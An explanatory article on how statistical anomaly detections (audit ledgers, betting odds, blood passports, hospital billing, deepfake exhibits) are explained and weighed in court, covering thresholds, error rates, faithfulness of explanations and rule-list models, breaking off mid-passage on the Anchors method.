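# Explaining Algorithmic Anomaly Findings in Court: Rules, Saliency Maps and Confidence Figures

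## What is an anomaly finding, and what must a court decide about it?

An anomaly finding is a result from statistical software indicating that some data depart from what its model of normal data predicts. The data may be an invoice, a scanned photograph or the betting on a football match. Auditors use such software to help test the entries in a company's ledger, as the international auditing standard ISA 240 requires. A ledger can hold hundreds of thousands of postings, and a detector can rank them so that people read only the top of the list. When an item from such a list becomes evidence in a lawsuit, somebody has to explain the finding to people who did not build the software and have no particular reason to trust it.

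### How a detector arrives at a flag

Examples of fraud are scarce, and the next fraud may look like none of the earlier ones, so a detector usually learns what normal data look like and measures departures from that. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines anomalies in terms of probability. Let p(x) be the probability density of an item x under the distribution of normal data (roughly, how common items like x are). An item is an anomaly if p(x) ≤ τ, where τ is a cut-off that someone has to choose. Nobody knows the true p, so the detector estimates it from past data, or estimates something that puts items in the same order. It then reverses the order to get an anomaly score, such as −log p(x), which is higher when the item looks less normal. The detector flags any item whose score passes a threshold.

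In *Anomaly Detection in General Ledger Data*, Gronewald, Rombach and colleagues (2026) generated an artificial ledger of 51,076 entries for a company that trades in garden tools, and trained an autoencoder on it. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses each entry, here from 92 numbers to 3, and then tries to rebuild the original. It rebuilds common patterns well and rare ones badly, so the rebuilding error can serve as the anomaly score. The researchers set the threshold at the 99th percentile of all the errors in the ledger, which flags the top 1 per cent, about 511 entries. An entirely honest ledger of the same size would also produce about 511 flags. The researchers had planted 573 anomalies, so the rule could not have caught them all even with a flawless score.

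Other thresholds work differently, but someone sets each one. Ruff and colleagues describe setting a threshold as balancing missed anomalies against false alarms, and the right balance depends on the application. An auditor can tolerate many false alarms because each one takes little time to check. When a court receives a flag from an audit tool, that flag depends on a threshold that suited the auditor.

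Which postings are flagged also depends on the choice of model. In *Machine learning for journal entry testing*, Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev (2026) planted five kinds of anomaly in four real client ledgers, including extreme amounts, postings to accounts that the company had never used, and unusual pairs of accounts. They then ran nine detectors. On the largest ledger, with about 280,000 postings, three of the detectors each placed an average of 98 planted anomalies in their top 100, but at least 95.8 of the 98 were postings to a never-used account. A detector that compares each posting with its nearest neighbours found only a third as many anomalies, but they were of several kinds. The method of converting account names into numbers also changed which anomalies the detectors found. A finding that an invoice is anomalous always depends on the model, its training data and the threshold,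 and another reasonable model may not flag the same invoice.

### Why "unusual" does not yet mean "tampered with"

A low p(x) means an item is rare. *Sequential Feature Explanations for Anomaly Detection* (Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a computer user who copies and prints far more than everyone else but turns out to have a harmless reason. The paper calls this a gap between statistics and semantics. Because of this gap, a human analyst normally investigates a flag before anyone acts on it.

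Ruff and colleagues divide the rare items further, using cats as the normal data. A dog is an anomaly in the strict sense, because a different process produced it. A LaPerm, a rare breed of cat, is an outlier, and a newly bred kind of cat is a novelty. Among invoices, the forgery would be an anomaly, an odd but honest invoice would be an outlier, and an invoice from a supplier that has just changed its billing software would be a novelty. The methods for detecting all three are essentially the same, so a court cannot tell from a high score alone which of the three it is looking at.

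The garden-tool ledger illustrates how many honest entries can look odd. Gronewald and colleagues first ran four standard audit rules on it, which flag the largest amounts, large cash payments, late entries and entries made at unusual hours. The rules caught all 573 planted anomalies because the researchers had planted them among entries that the rules select. They also flagged 10,019 normal entries. Feeding the rules' results into a learned detector cut the false alarms to 1,881 and still caught every anomaly. Of those false alarms, 1,571 had triggered at least one rule, and 284 of the remaining 310 concerned purchases and sales of a single product. The ledger is synthetic and fairly simple, so the counts will not apply to a real company, but legitimate trade in one product can probably cause many false alarms there too.

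Some innocent causes of an anomaly leave a trace in the data. In *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies*, Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken (2026) separate measurement errors, where a normal event was recorded wrongly, from real changes in the process that produced the event. They do this by checking whether the deviation carries through to other values that depend on the odd one. If a clerk mistypes an amount on an invoice, the delivery note and the bank payment still fit the correct figure, but if the supplier raised the price, the payment rises too. Where nothing else in the data depends on the odd value, the two explanations fit equally well. Applied to forgery, this test has a further limit. A forger who changes one figure on an invoice after the payment has gone through leaves the same pattern as a clerk who mistyped it, so the data may show that the figure is wrong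 without showing why somebody wrote it.

### An invented example

In this invented example, a company has 10,000 invoices on file, of which 9,900 are genuine and 100 have been altered. A detector scores them all and flags 90 of the altered invoices and 198 of the genuine ones. Its false-positive rate, the share of genuine items that it wrongly flags, is 198 out of 9,900, or 2 per cent. One flagged invoice, together with its scanned image, becomes the disputed exhibit in a lawsuit.

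In a real dispute nobody could simply look up the true number of altered invoices. The invented example supplies it so that there is a right answer to compare with. The 2 per cent does not show how strongly the flag counts against the disputed invoice, which takes a further calculation.

### Who needs the finding explained

A court must decide whether it may consider a piece of evidence at all (admissibility) and, if so, how much the evidence should count (weight). The rules differ between countries and kinds of court, but broadly a judge decides admissibility, and the jury decides weight, or the judge does if there is no jury.

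The judge who rules on admissibility must be able to tell whether the detector is a sound method for this sort of question without first deciding whether the disputed invoice is a forgery. A vivid account of one flag helps little with that. The judge or jury assessing weight has the narrower job of working out how far the flag should change their belief about this one invoice, and recognising when it should hardly change it.

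Opposing counsel needs something to test, such as a step in the calculation, an input that may be wrong, or enough detail for another expert to rerun the analysis. An explanation that counsel cannot check is just another assertion. The expert who testifies must state truthfully what the software computed and what they don't know about it, which may be a lot if another firm built the detector.

In *XAI-CF*, a survey of explainable AI in the forensic analysis of digital devices, Alam and Altiparmak (2024) identify a wider audience for explanations that includes developers of forensic tools, analysts, members of the court, and anyone legally involved in the case, such as the accused. They argue that opacity makes an AI analysis hard to admit in court, but also that those legally involved in the case may study an explanation to evade the detector next time. The detector's owner therefore has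 a reason to withhold details that opposing counsel may need.

### Four questions for any explanation

An explanation of the disputed invoice may answer some of these questions and leave the others open:

1. What in the data triggered the flag?
2. Does the explanation match the model's calculation?
3. How often does the method flag genuine data?
4. What innocent causes would produce the same result?

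The question of what makes an invoice unusual and the question of what drove the model's score call for different kinds of evidence. An answer to the first might be "the bank account on the invoice is new and the amount is high". Most explanation methods in the research literature are designed to give this kind of answer. Suhr and colleagues complain that existing methods mostly name the responsible features and ignore how the deviation came about. To check whether the new bank account really drove the score, someone needs access to the model, or at least the ability to feed it altered invoices and watch the score.

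The false-positive rate cannot be determined from an individual invoice. Measuring it requires validation, meaning tests on cases with known answers under conditions like those of the case at hand. Real ledgers seldom come with known answers. Gronewald and colleagues had to treat every unlabelled entry in their client ledgers as normal, knowing that some might be undetected anomalies. The data often don't show innocent causes either, so someone who knows the business has to say whether suppliers change banks in January or whether the office scanner smears digits.

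### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

An interpretable model, such as a short list of rules or a small decision tree, is simple enough that a person can follow its whole calculation, so the model itself serves as the explanation. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. The method often does this without looking inside the model, by sending it many inputs and recording the outputs. Researchers disagree about whether choosing an interpretable model means giving up accuracy.

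Most anomaly detectors in common use need post-hoc explanation. Diop (2026), in *Witnesses Explain Anomalies*, observes that they return a score without showing which features drove it. Analysts then add an explanation with LIME or SHAP, two tools that credit each input with part of the output. These tools query the detector thousands of times for each item and only approximate it. Diop proposes a detector that measures the data along many directions, each a weighted mix of the inputs, and records the directions along which an item lies too far from the middle. Those directions are part of the scoring itself and show which inputs were responsible. In Diop's own tests, these built-in explanations were more faithful than those of LIME and SHAP. But the final score combines so many random directions that no juror will be able to follow all of it. A detector can evidently produce its own explanations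 without being interpretable in the strict sense.

Some explanations are made without examining the detector. *Financial Audit Assistance using Misinformation Detection and Explanation* (2026) starts from a company that some unknown technique has already flagged, and looks for features or rules that make its accounts stand out. This can help an investigator, but it explains why the company looks unusual, which may have little to do with why the detector flagged it. Siddiqui and colleagues made the same objection to an earlier method of this type.

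### Faithfulness, plausibility and NIST's four principles

The objection is about faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Suppose the expert in the invented case testifies that the detector flagged the invoice because its amount falls just below the limit for a manager's signature. Most people would find that persuasive because it supplies a motive. If the score came from an unusual tax code, the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, and counsel will cross-examine the expert about the wrong feature.

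CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, warns that people can find a rationale after the event for almost any combination of features, particularly one that fits a story they already favour. It also warns that users find saliency maps, which colour the parts of an input by their measured influence on the output, intuitive but may still draw the wrong conclusion about how the system behaves. *FoMo X* (2026), a paper on explaining outlier detectors, notes that the correct explanation of an outlier is rarely defined, which makes explanations hard for researchers to check as well.

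The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) built a similar distinction into its report NISTIR 8312. There Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, propose the following for systems that ought to be explainable:

- **Explanation:** the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- **Meaningful:** the intended audience can understand the explanation.
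- **Explanation accuracy:** the explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output or the system's process.
- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions for which its makers designed it, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

The first principle sets no standard of quality, so a bad explanation satisfies it. The second concerns comprehension, which is close to plausibility, but a person can understand an explanation without believing it. The third is faithfulness, which Phillips and colleagues distinguish from decision accuracy, meaning whether the system's answer is right. An explanation can be false even when the detector correctly flags a forged invoice, and true even when it wrongly flags a genuine one.

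Phillips and colleagues accept that it is hard to make an explanation both understandable and accurate, because a full account may lose its audience and a short one leaves things out. They also cite research on evidence before juries which found most types of explanation from forensic scientists misleading or prone to confusion, so human experts do not set a high standard for algorithms to meet.

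The report is technical guidance and has no force as a rule of evidence. Its knowledge limits principle would matter a good deal if, say, the detector had been trained on typed invoices and the exhibit were handwritten. But none of the four principles requires anyone to state how often the system flags genuine data, or which innocent causes would produce the same flag. A detector could meet all four, and the court would still lack answers to the third and fourth questions.

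### Warranted confidence

An explanation usually aims to make its audience more confident of a claim, which is desirable only when the claim is true. Warranted confidence rises when the finding is right and falls when it is wrong. A judge might at first put the chance of alteration at 60 per cent for each of two flagged invoices from the invented example, one altered and one genuine. If an explanation moves the judge to 80 per cent on both, the judge is more confident but no better at telling them apart. The explanation has then encouraged overreliance, which means accepting a machine's output when it is wrong. If it instead moves the judge to 80 per cent on the altered invoice and 40 per cent on the genuine one, the extra confidence is warranted.

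A study of judges or jurors must therefore include both correct and incorrect findings, and its designers must know which are which. If they show people only correct findings, or only ask how much people trust the software, they cannot distinguish warranted from unwarranted confidence.

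## How have courts and tribunals dealt with anomaly findings so far?

Decided cases show what information a tribunal had when it accepted or rejected an anomaly finding. They don't show how accurately courts judge this kind of evidence, because judges seldom learn afterwards whether a finding was right. In the oldest cases, which predate any software, an expert did by hand what a detector does now.

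### A signature that matched too well

Sylvia Ann Howland of Massachusetts died in 1865 and left about two million dollars. Her will put roughly half of it in trust for her niece, Hetty Robinson. Robinson then produced an earlier will that left her everything. A page attached to it, in Robinson's handwriting and bearing Howland's signature, revoked all other wills, earlier or later. Howland's executor replied that somebody had traced the signature on that page from the genuine one on the earlier will.

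The anomaly in this case was that two signatures seemed to match too closely. Benjamin Peirce, a Harvard mathematician, and his son Charles overlaid 42 of Howland's signatures in all 861 possible pairs and counted how many of the 30 downstrokes coincided in each pair. The average was about 6, or one in five. All 30 coincided between the genuine signature on the will and the disputed one. If each downstroke has a one-in-five chance of matching, independently of the others, the chance that all 30 match is (1/5)³⁰.

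According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Associate Justice Nathan Clifford, Robinson v. Mandell (1868)*, Peirce put the odds at one in 2,666 millions of millions of millions, and called so vast an improbability "practically an impossibility". But five to the power of 30 is about 931 millions of millions of millions, roughly a third of his figure. A match rate of 0.193 instead of 0.2 would give the number he stated, so perhaps he rounded the rate when he described it. The discrepancy doesn't affect his conclusion, but opposing counsel can find this sort of thing when an expert shows the whole calculation. Peirce also said that both signatures stood at the same distance from the edge of the page, which made the coincidence "probably a hundred-fold" less likely, though that number looks like a guess.

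The assumption of independence matters far more. Suppose, for illustration, that Howland's downstrokes came in six groups of five, and that the strokes in each group either all matched or all failed to match. The chance of a complete match would then be (1/5)⁶, or one in 15,625. That is still small, but a jury might reasonably weigh it against other evidence, which nobody would do with Peirce's figure. Peirce offered some support for his model by comparing the number of matches across all his pairs with the binomial distribution, which independent strokes would produce, and the two agreed fairly well. But pairs with five or eight matches are weak evidence of how often 30 occur. Two signatures written at one sitting, with the same pen, may also resemble each other more than signatures written years apart.

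Robinson v. Mandell is probably the first US federal case in which anyone presented statistical evidence, but the court did not rule on whether such evidence was any good. Robinson's side called many experts of its own, and no jury ever chose between the two sides' experts. Justice Clifford dismissed the case because Massachusetts law barred a person who had made a contract with someone now dead from testifying about it against the executor. Without Robinson's testimony, her evidence of an agreement with her aunt was too thin. He acknowledged that the expert evidence raised new and important questions, but declined to decide them.

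### Lucia de Berk and the 1 in 342 million

In March 2003 a court in The Hague sentenced Lucia de Berk, a paediatric nurse, to life in prison for four murders and three attempted murders. The next year an appeal court convicted her of seven murders and three attempts. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence* (2022) recounts that colleagues had gossiped for months about her difficult childhood and striking personality before the hospital's suspicions grew stronger. Investigators then linked her to more deaths at other places where she had worked.

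Three wards had 27 "incidents", meaning deaths or medical emergencies that somebody thought suspicious, in 1,734 shifts. De Berk worked 201 of those shifts, and the anomaly finding in her case was that 14 of the incidents occurred during them. If the incidents had been spread randomly across all the shifts, about three would be expected during hers.

Henk Elffers, a law psychologist with a degree in mathematics, calculated for the court how improbable this was. His model distributed a ward's incidents at random among all its shifts and calculated how often one nurse's shifts would receive as many as de Berk's did. *On the (ab)use of statistics in the legal case against the nurse* explains that the model assumes an innocent de Berk had the same chance of meeting an incident in any shift as every other nurse. Elffers did this for each ward, multiplied the three results, and arrived at 1 in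 342 million.

Multiplying the three results was a mistake. Each was a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if only chance is at work, and a product of p-values is not a p-value. An innocent nurse who worked on 20 wards and got an ordinary p-value of 0.5 on each would end up with a product of about one in a million, and each additional ward would make her look guiltier. *Statistical issues in Serial Killer Nurse cases* (2021) calls the error elementary and says it came to light only several years later, after Elffers's reports had become public.

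The counts were also disputed. *Data selection and confounding in the court case of Lucia de Berk* (2007) repeated the calculation with the three wards pooled, which avoids the multiplication, and with corrected counts named after the philosopher Ton Derksen, a critic of the conviction. Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong (2010), in *Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)*, kept the court's data but dropped the assumption that all nurses are alike.

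| Data | Method | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Original counts | Three wards separately, results multiplied | 1 in 342 million |
| Original counts | Wards pooled | 1 in 141,494 |
| Corrected counts | Three wards separately, results multiplied | 1 in 688 |
| Corrected counts | Wards pooled | about 1 in 1.6 |
| Original counts | Wards pooled, nurses allowed to differ | 1 in 49 |

(The first four figures make an allowance for the number of nurses, any of whom chance might have singled out. The last concerns one nurse picked in advance, so the rows are not strictly comparable.)

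The last row allows for harmless differences between nurses. Some work more nights, some get the sickest patients, and some call a doctor sooner, so more events in their shifts are recorded as incidents. Suppose each nurse has her own underlying rate, and these rates follow an exponential distribution (many nurses with low rates, a few with high ones) whose average equals the overall rate on the wards. For someone with 201 shifts, the expected number of incidents is μ = 201 × 27/1,734, or about 3.13. Under this model the chance of 14 or more is (μ/(1 + μ))¹⁴ = 0.758¹⁴, or about 0.0206, which is one in 49. Nobody has shown that nurses' rates follow this distribution, so one in 49 can't be taken as the true figure either. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence* gives a chance as high as one in 25. A probability that changes from one in millions to one in dozens when a background assumption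 changes can't support a murder conviction.

All these calculations take the list of incidents as given, but the list was compromised. *Statistical issues in Serial Killer Nurse cases* reports that several medical experts classified certain incidents as inexplicable, and hence suspicious, explicitly because de Berk had been present. The number of incidents in her presence then counted against her. No recalculation can correct this, and somebody would have to classify the events again without knowing who was on duty.

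The appeal judges wrote in 2004 that "a statistical calculation of probability" played no part in their verdict, which they said rested on medical evidence. Gill and colleagues doubt this, with good reason, because the medical evidence was partly derived from the statistics. The rest of the case was weak. It consisted of toxicological evidence for two patients and a diary in which de Berk wrote of "a very great secret" on a day when a patient had died. After statisticians and others campaigned against the conviction and new medical evidence emerged, a court retried the case in 2010 and acquitted her.

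### Betting markets and the Skënderbeu case

UEFA, the governing body of European football, uses the Betting Fraud Detection System, which compares bookmakers' odds before and during a match with the odds a model predicts from the teams' strength, the score and the time left. When the two sets of odds diverge sharply, analysts look for an ordinary reason, such as an injury to a key player, a weakened line-up, or a team with nothing left to play for. If they find none, they write a report describing how the odds moved and what happened on the pitch.

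Reports of this kind covered more than 50 matches played by the Albanian champions, KS Skënderbeu. UEFA first kept the club out of its competitions for a season as a precaution. In 2018 it excluded the club for ten years and fined it one million euros for activities aimed at arranging the outcome of matches. Skënderbeu appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, the tribunal in Lausanne that hears most international sports disputes, and lost in July 2019.

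In a statement on the award, UEFA called it further confirmation that its detection system was reliable. When the club took the case to the Swiss Federal Tribunal, Switzerland's highest court, and lost again, UEFA announced that this court had also found the system credible and reliable. Both statements come from the winning party. The Tribunal's judgment adds less independent support than the second statement suggests, because the court reviews arbitration awards on narrow grounds and normally takes the facts as the arbitrators found them. A lost appeal shows that a panel was satisfied with the evidence about one club, but not how often the system flags an honest match.

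The arbitrators based their decision on more than a chart of odds. In 2016, a panel of the same court ruled on Skënderbeu's earlier one-season exclusion and distinguished the quantitative part of a betting report from the analysts' assessment of it. The panel held that the numbers need support from other, external elements that point the same way to justify a finding that somebody fixed a match. The standard of proof also helped UEFA. Sports arbitrators must be "comfortably satisfied", which is a higher standard than more likely than not but lower than the certainty a criminal court requires.

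A separate dispute over Skënderbeu, involving the Albanian football association, ended differently. The association's ethics committee had imposed its own sanctions on the club, and a Court of Arbitration for Sport panel set them aside after a hearing in January 2018. The panel explained that the association had lacked a proper legal basis for the sanctions and that the reliability of the evidence was not the problem. It called the betting reports a valuable tool. A tribunal can therefore accept an anomaly finding and still rule against the party that relies on it.

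### Blood profiles and the expert panel

The Athlete Biological Passport, which the World Anti-Doping Agency introduced in 2009, sets out more fully what people must do after a flag. It tracks the effects of doping on an athlete's blood over months or years, so it can catch someone who has never failed an ordinary drug test. Its main measures include the concentration of haemoglobin, which carries oxygen, and the share of very young red cells. A transfusion raises the haemoglobin concentration, and the body then makes fewer red cells of its own, which lowers the share of young ones.

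The statistical part, known as the adaptive model, starts with the range of values found among athletes in general and shifts towards a personal range as an athlete's own results accumulate. It therefore doesn't keep flagging a rider whose haemoglobin has always been high, but it may flag a jump that would look ordinary in another athlete. The designers set the limits so that a single value from a clean, healthy athlete should fall outside them no more than about one time in a hundred. With thousands of athletes tested, that would still produce many false alarms, so no athlete is found guilty on a flag alone.

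An expert reviews the profile without knowing the athlete's name and considers whether altitude, illness, dehydration, blood loss or poor handling of the sample could explain it. If doping still seems the likely cause, two more experts examine the profile, and the case goes ahead only if all three agree. The athlete can then offer an explanation, which the panel must consider before anyone brings a charge. An athlete with medical advice can challenge the experts' reasoning. For example, altitude would produce a particular pattern of blood values on particular dates, and training records show where the athlete was.

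Tribunals have not always accepted the panel's opinion, even when its three experts agreed. In 2010 an Italian tribunal cleared the cyclist Franco Pellizotti, whose profile the experts had judged suspicious. The International Cycling Union appealed, and in 2011 the Court of Arbitration for Sport banned him for two years. The Czech rider Roman Kreuziger also faced a charge after the experts rejected his explanation. A Czech panel cleared him in 2014, and the following year the cycling union and the anti-doping agency withdrew their appeal shortly before the hearing.

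In the de Berk case, the experts knew whose shifts were under suspicion when they decided which deaths were inexplicable. Passport experts, by contrast, start with profiles that carry no names, which removes one source of bias, though they may still know that the software has flagged one. Betting analysts are less protected from bias, because an analyst who has just seen strange odds on a match may well take a defender's missed tackle as a sign of bribery.

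### Hospital bills and the "obvious alternative explanation"

Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people, pays a hospital more when a patient has certain serious secondary diagnoses. Integra Med Analytics, a data company, analysed Medicare claims from 2011 to 2017 and found that Baylor Scott & White Health's Texas hospitals recorded three of these diagnoses (encephalopathy, respiratory failure and severe malnutrition) at rates well above the national average. Integra sued under the False Claims Act, which lets a private party bring a case on the government's behalf, and alleged $61.8 million in fraudulent claims.

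Integra had said that patients' characteristics, county demographics, the attending physician and regional differences could not explain the gap, and it concluded that its analyses "prove" fraud. In *USA v. Baylor Scott & White Health* (2020), three Fifth Circuit judges upheld the dismissal of the case. They said a complaint fails if the facts in it fit both the alleged wrongdoing and a lawful, "obvious alternative explanation". They thought there was one here, since Baylor might simply have adapted sooner than other hospitals to a 2007 change in Medicare's payment rules. The agency that runs Medicare had expected hospitals to code more of these diagnoses as a result of the change, and had said there was nothing improper in taking full advantage.

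The judges found support for this in Integra's own figures. Other hospitals' rates rose every year and were converging with Baylor's. For severe malnutrition, the others coded at a higher rate in 2017 than Baylor had in 2015, and for respiratory failure they had passed Baylor's 2011 level. In Ruff and colleagues' terms, the court treated Baylor as a novelty, while Integra alleged a true anomaly.

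This reasoning is partly sound. Integra controlled for who the patients were and where they lived, but not for how fast a hospital adapts to new rules. But convergence doesn't distinguish the two explanations as well as the court implied. If inflated coding is profitable, other hospitals may copy it, and their rates will rise towards those of the hospital that started it. To find out which explanation is right, somebody would have to check whether the diagnoses in a sample of patient records were justified. Integra had no right to those records yet, because the court dismissed the case before discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over documents.

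The company also offered examples of individual claims, but each gave only some patient details and a diagnosis, without showing why the diagnosis was false. A former medical coder said managers had pressed her to code unethically, but she did not say what they had told her to do. The judges added that a single statistic, that Baylor heart-surgery patients went on ventilators at over twice the national rate, did not amount to the particulars of a fraud.

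The judges wrote that statistics can help a fraud complaint survive when particular details accompany them, and cited a customs case about imported pipe fittings without the required markings. In that case, the plaintiff had statistics, an expert's analysis, photographs of unmarked pipes, a witness who had received some, and shipment records. The judges also distinguished another of Integra's lawsuits, in which a physical therapist recalled being told to record 15 minutes for an evaluation that needed 45 and bill the rest as therapy.

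In its *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2020), Integra asked the US Supreme Court how far a plaintiff must rule out other explanations at this early stage, and complained that the judges had disregarded facts that contradicted their own explanation. The question is fair, because someone can nearly always think of another innocent cause. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in December 2020. The law firm Jones Day wrote in *Supreme Court Leaves Fifth Circuit False Claims Act Ruling Intact* (2021) that this solidified the ruling. That seems too strong, because the Court expresses no view on the merits when it declines to hear a case, and the Fifth Circuit had designated its opinion as non-precedential except in limited circumstances.

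### Fabricated video in a California courtroom

In Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield (2025), a housing dispute, Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed the anomaly herself, without a detector flagging it. The plaintiffs represented themselves, according to Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts*. They had asked for judgment without a trial and attached videos, photographs and messages as evidence, including two videos that supposedly showed a witness named Geri Haas.

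According to eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025), the judge compared the suspect videos with a third video of Haas that seemed to be real. The accent, pauses, gestures and facial expressions all differed. In the suspect videos, the speaker was monotone and used odd words, the footage looped, and the mouth did not match the sound. Another exhibit, supposedly a picture from a doorbell camera, showed a man in colour against a black-and-white background. The judge concluded that somebody had stitched him in.

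These reasons are easy to understand, and opposing parties can look at the same images and disagree, but the reasons have no known error rate. A nervous person reading from a script may also speak in a monotone and pause in the wrong places. The genuine video helps a good deal because the judge can compare the speaker with Haas herself instead of with a general notion of how witnesses behave. The conflict between colour and black and white is even better evidence, because it is hard to think of an ordinary camera fault that would produce it.

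The judge also relied on metadata, the information a file carries about its origin. According to its metadata, one video came from an iPhone 6 Plus running an old version of Apple's system. Apple's own AI features need a much newer phone, so the judge did not believe the plaintiff's account of why the speaker seemed robotic. This inference is weaker than it looks, because anyone can make a fake video with other software on another machine, and the judge suspected that someone had added to the metadata later. Michael Berman, who writes on electronic evidence, quotes this part of the order at length and compares it to an earlier case, Rossbach v. Montefiore, where a forensic expert showed that a plaintiff's iPhone 5 could not have displayed an emoji that appeared in a supposed text message. That inference is stronger, because the emoji was part of the exhibit and anyone with the same model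 of phone and system could test the claim.

The judge had ordered the plaintiffs to answer questions under oath, and one of them, Maridol Mendones, declared that AI had been used in all four videos in that group and blamed Haas for supplying them. Her statement was more persuasive evidence than the metadata or the judge's own impressions. After that, the main dispute was over who was responsible. The plaintiffs did not attend the hearing on 9 September 2025, and the judge dismissed their case for good, though she decided against referring them for criminal prosecution. *Judge Horrified as Lawyers Submit Evidence in Court That Was Faked*, a news aggregator's item, reports that the plaintiffs later argued she had not proved the use of AI, and that she refused to reconsider in November.

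The judge had recognized a crude fake by paying close attention, but several other exhibits still troubled her. She wrote that the court did not have "the time, funding, or technical expertise" to analyze them forensically, and she made no finding that they were forged. She also rejected the milder penalty of excluding only the proven fakes, because others might get past both the court and the opposing party.

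### What the tribunals that accepted a finding had been given

In the sports cases and in Mendones, the tribunal had evidence about the same event besides the flag: the play on the pitch, the physiology of a transfusion, a genuine recording of the witness, an admission under oath. Someone had also tested innocent explanations, and the accused party had a chance to propose others. Integra had a flag and a list of controls, but nothing specific about any individual false bill.

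The first Dutch courts also seemed to have outside evidence, from medical experts, but they reached the wrong verdict. The doctors had relied on the existing suspicion of de Berk when deciding what was suspicious. It therefore matters whether the second piece of evidence would have been the same if nobody had raised the flag. A bank record showing a different amount for the disputed invoice in the invented example would pass that test, but the opinion of an auditor who studied the scan after hearing the anomaly score might not.

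Error rates played a surprisingly small part in these cases. Only the blood passport came with a stated false-alarm rate, and that rate applies to the software's flags before any expert reviews them. It doesn't measure how often the experts are wrong, and neither does agreement among three of them.

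## What does a rule-based explanation reveal?

In the Mendones case, Judge Kolakowski gave reasons that anybody could check against the exhibits, such as a man in colour against a black-and-white background. A rule-based explanation is an attempt to get such reasons from software. It might read, "If the amount is just under the approval limit and the supplier's bank account changed within the last 30 days, flag the invoice."

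People use "rule-based explanation" to mean three different things. The detector may itself be a list of if-then rules. It may instead be a neural network or something equally opaque, with a separate method producing rules that imitate it. Or the rules may be rules in a lawyer's sense, with exceptions and rebuttals, used to argue about whether somebody altered an invoice. A rule is certain to be the real reason for a flag only in the first case.

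### A detector that is itself a list of rules

To classify an item with a rule list, the software works down the list and stops at the first rule that fits, as *Learning Fair Rule Lists* (2019) describes. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, give an example that predicts whether an offender will reoffend within two years:

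1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict yes.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict yes.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three earlier offences, predict yes.
4. Otherwise, predict no.

That is the entire model. Opposing counsel can see that a 23-year-old with two earlier offences gets a yes while a 24-year-old with three gets a no, and can ask for a justification. On data from Broward County, Florida, lists of this kind were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score whose formula is secret. (Cynthia Rudin, one of the paper's authors, later argued with the law professor Brandon Garrett that courts should require interpretable models.)

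Anyone can write a rule list, but finding the best one is hard because the number of possible lists is enormous. Older methods are greedy, meaning that they pick the best-looking rule at each step and never go back, so nobody knows how far the result is from the best. The algorithm in the paper, CORELS, does find the best list, in a specific sense. It needs examples with known answers, and it describes each example by yes/no features such as "more than three earlier offences". It first collects candidate rules that fit enough of the examples to matter. Then it looks for the list with the lowest value of

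R = (share of examples the list gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules),

where λ is a penalty that somebody chooses in order to keep the list short.

CORELS can find the list with the lowest R without examining every list. Once a rule has caught an example, no later rule can change the answer for it, so the mistakes of a half-built list are permanent. In the invented example, the rule about approval limits and bank accounts fits 120 of the 10,000 invoices, and 60 of those were altered, so the rule gets 60 invoices wrong whichever answer it gives. If λ is 0.001, any list that starts with this rule has an R of at least 0.006 + 0.001 = 0.007. If the algorithm has already found a list with an R of 0.0065, it can discard all the lists that start this way without examining them. When several orderings of the same rules catch the same examples, it keeps only the most accurate one. Once it has examined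 or discarded every list, the best one it has found comes with a certificate of optimality, a proof that no other list has a lower R.

The certificate covers only the training examples, the candidate rules and the chosen λ, and a certified list can be useless. In the invented example, a list with no rules labels every invoice genuine and makes 100 mistakes, so its R is 0.010. A list with only the approval-limit rule also makes 100 mistakes, wrongly flagging 60 genuine invoices and missing 40 altered ones, but the penalty raises its R to 0.011. CORELS would therefore select the list with no rules. Even the original detector, with 198 false alarms and 10 misses, makes more mistakes than that list.

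The problem with R is that it counts a missed forgery and a false alarm equally. Angelino and colleagues acknowledge that their models do not account for the consequences of true and false positives, and say that one could extend CORELS to weight the two classes differently. If a missed forgery counts as much as ten false alarms, a weighting that somebody would have to defend, the total weighted error is 1,000 for flagging nothing, 460 for the single rule and 298 for the detector.

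On the data sets in the paper, which had hundreds of candidate rules and thousands of examples, CORELS generally found the best list within seconds and proved it was the best within about ten minutes. Its lists matched random forests, which combine many decision trees and are hard to follow, at predicting reoffending and whether police would find a weapon on someone they had stopped. This is good evidence that an opaque model can be unnecessary, but it is weaker evidence about invoices, because a company that knows of only six past forgeries can't train CORELS on them. It could train CORELS on the flags of its existing detector, but the resulting rules would then describe the detector rather than the forgeries.

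### Rules extracted from an opaque detector

Researchers have developed many methods for extracting rules from a trained network. *From explanation to intervention*, a paper on networks that analyze medical images, sorts these methods into pedagogical ones, which use only the network's inputs and outputs, decompositional ones, which use its internal parts, and eclectic ones, which combine the two. In litigation, the methods differ partly in the access they require. An expert can apply a pedagogical method to a detector whose owner will run it but won't disclose its internals, while a decompositional method requires the owner to hand over the network.

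ECLAIRE, from *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (2021), is a decompositional method. A network processes its input in layers, each passing numbers to the next. ECLAIRE first learns rules that connect the numbers inside a layer to the network's final answer. A person could not interpret those rules, so ECLAIRE replaces each of their conditions with conditions on the original input. The final set of rules describes the whole network and may be very large.

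Someone defending a single invoice mostly wants to know about that invoice. Anchors, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2018, is a pedagogical method that looks for a short rule around one case. The search goes as follows:

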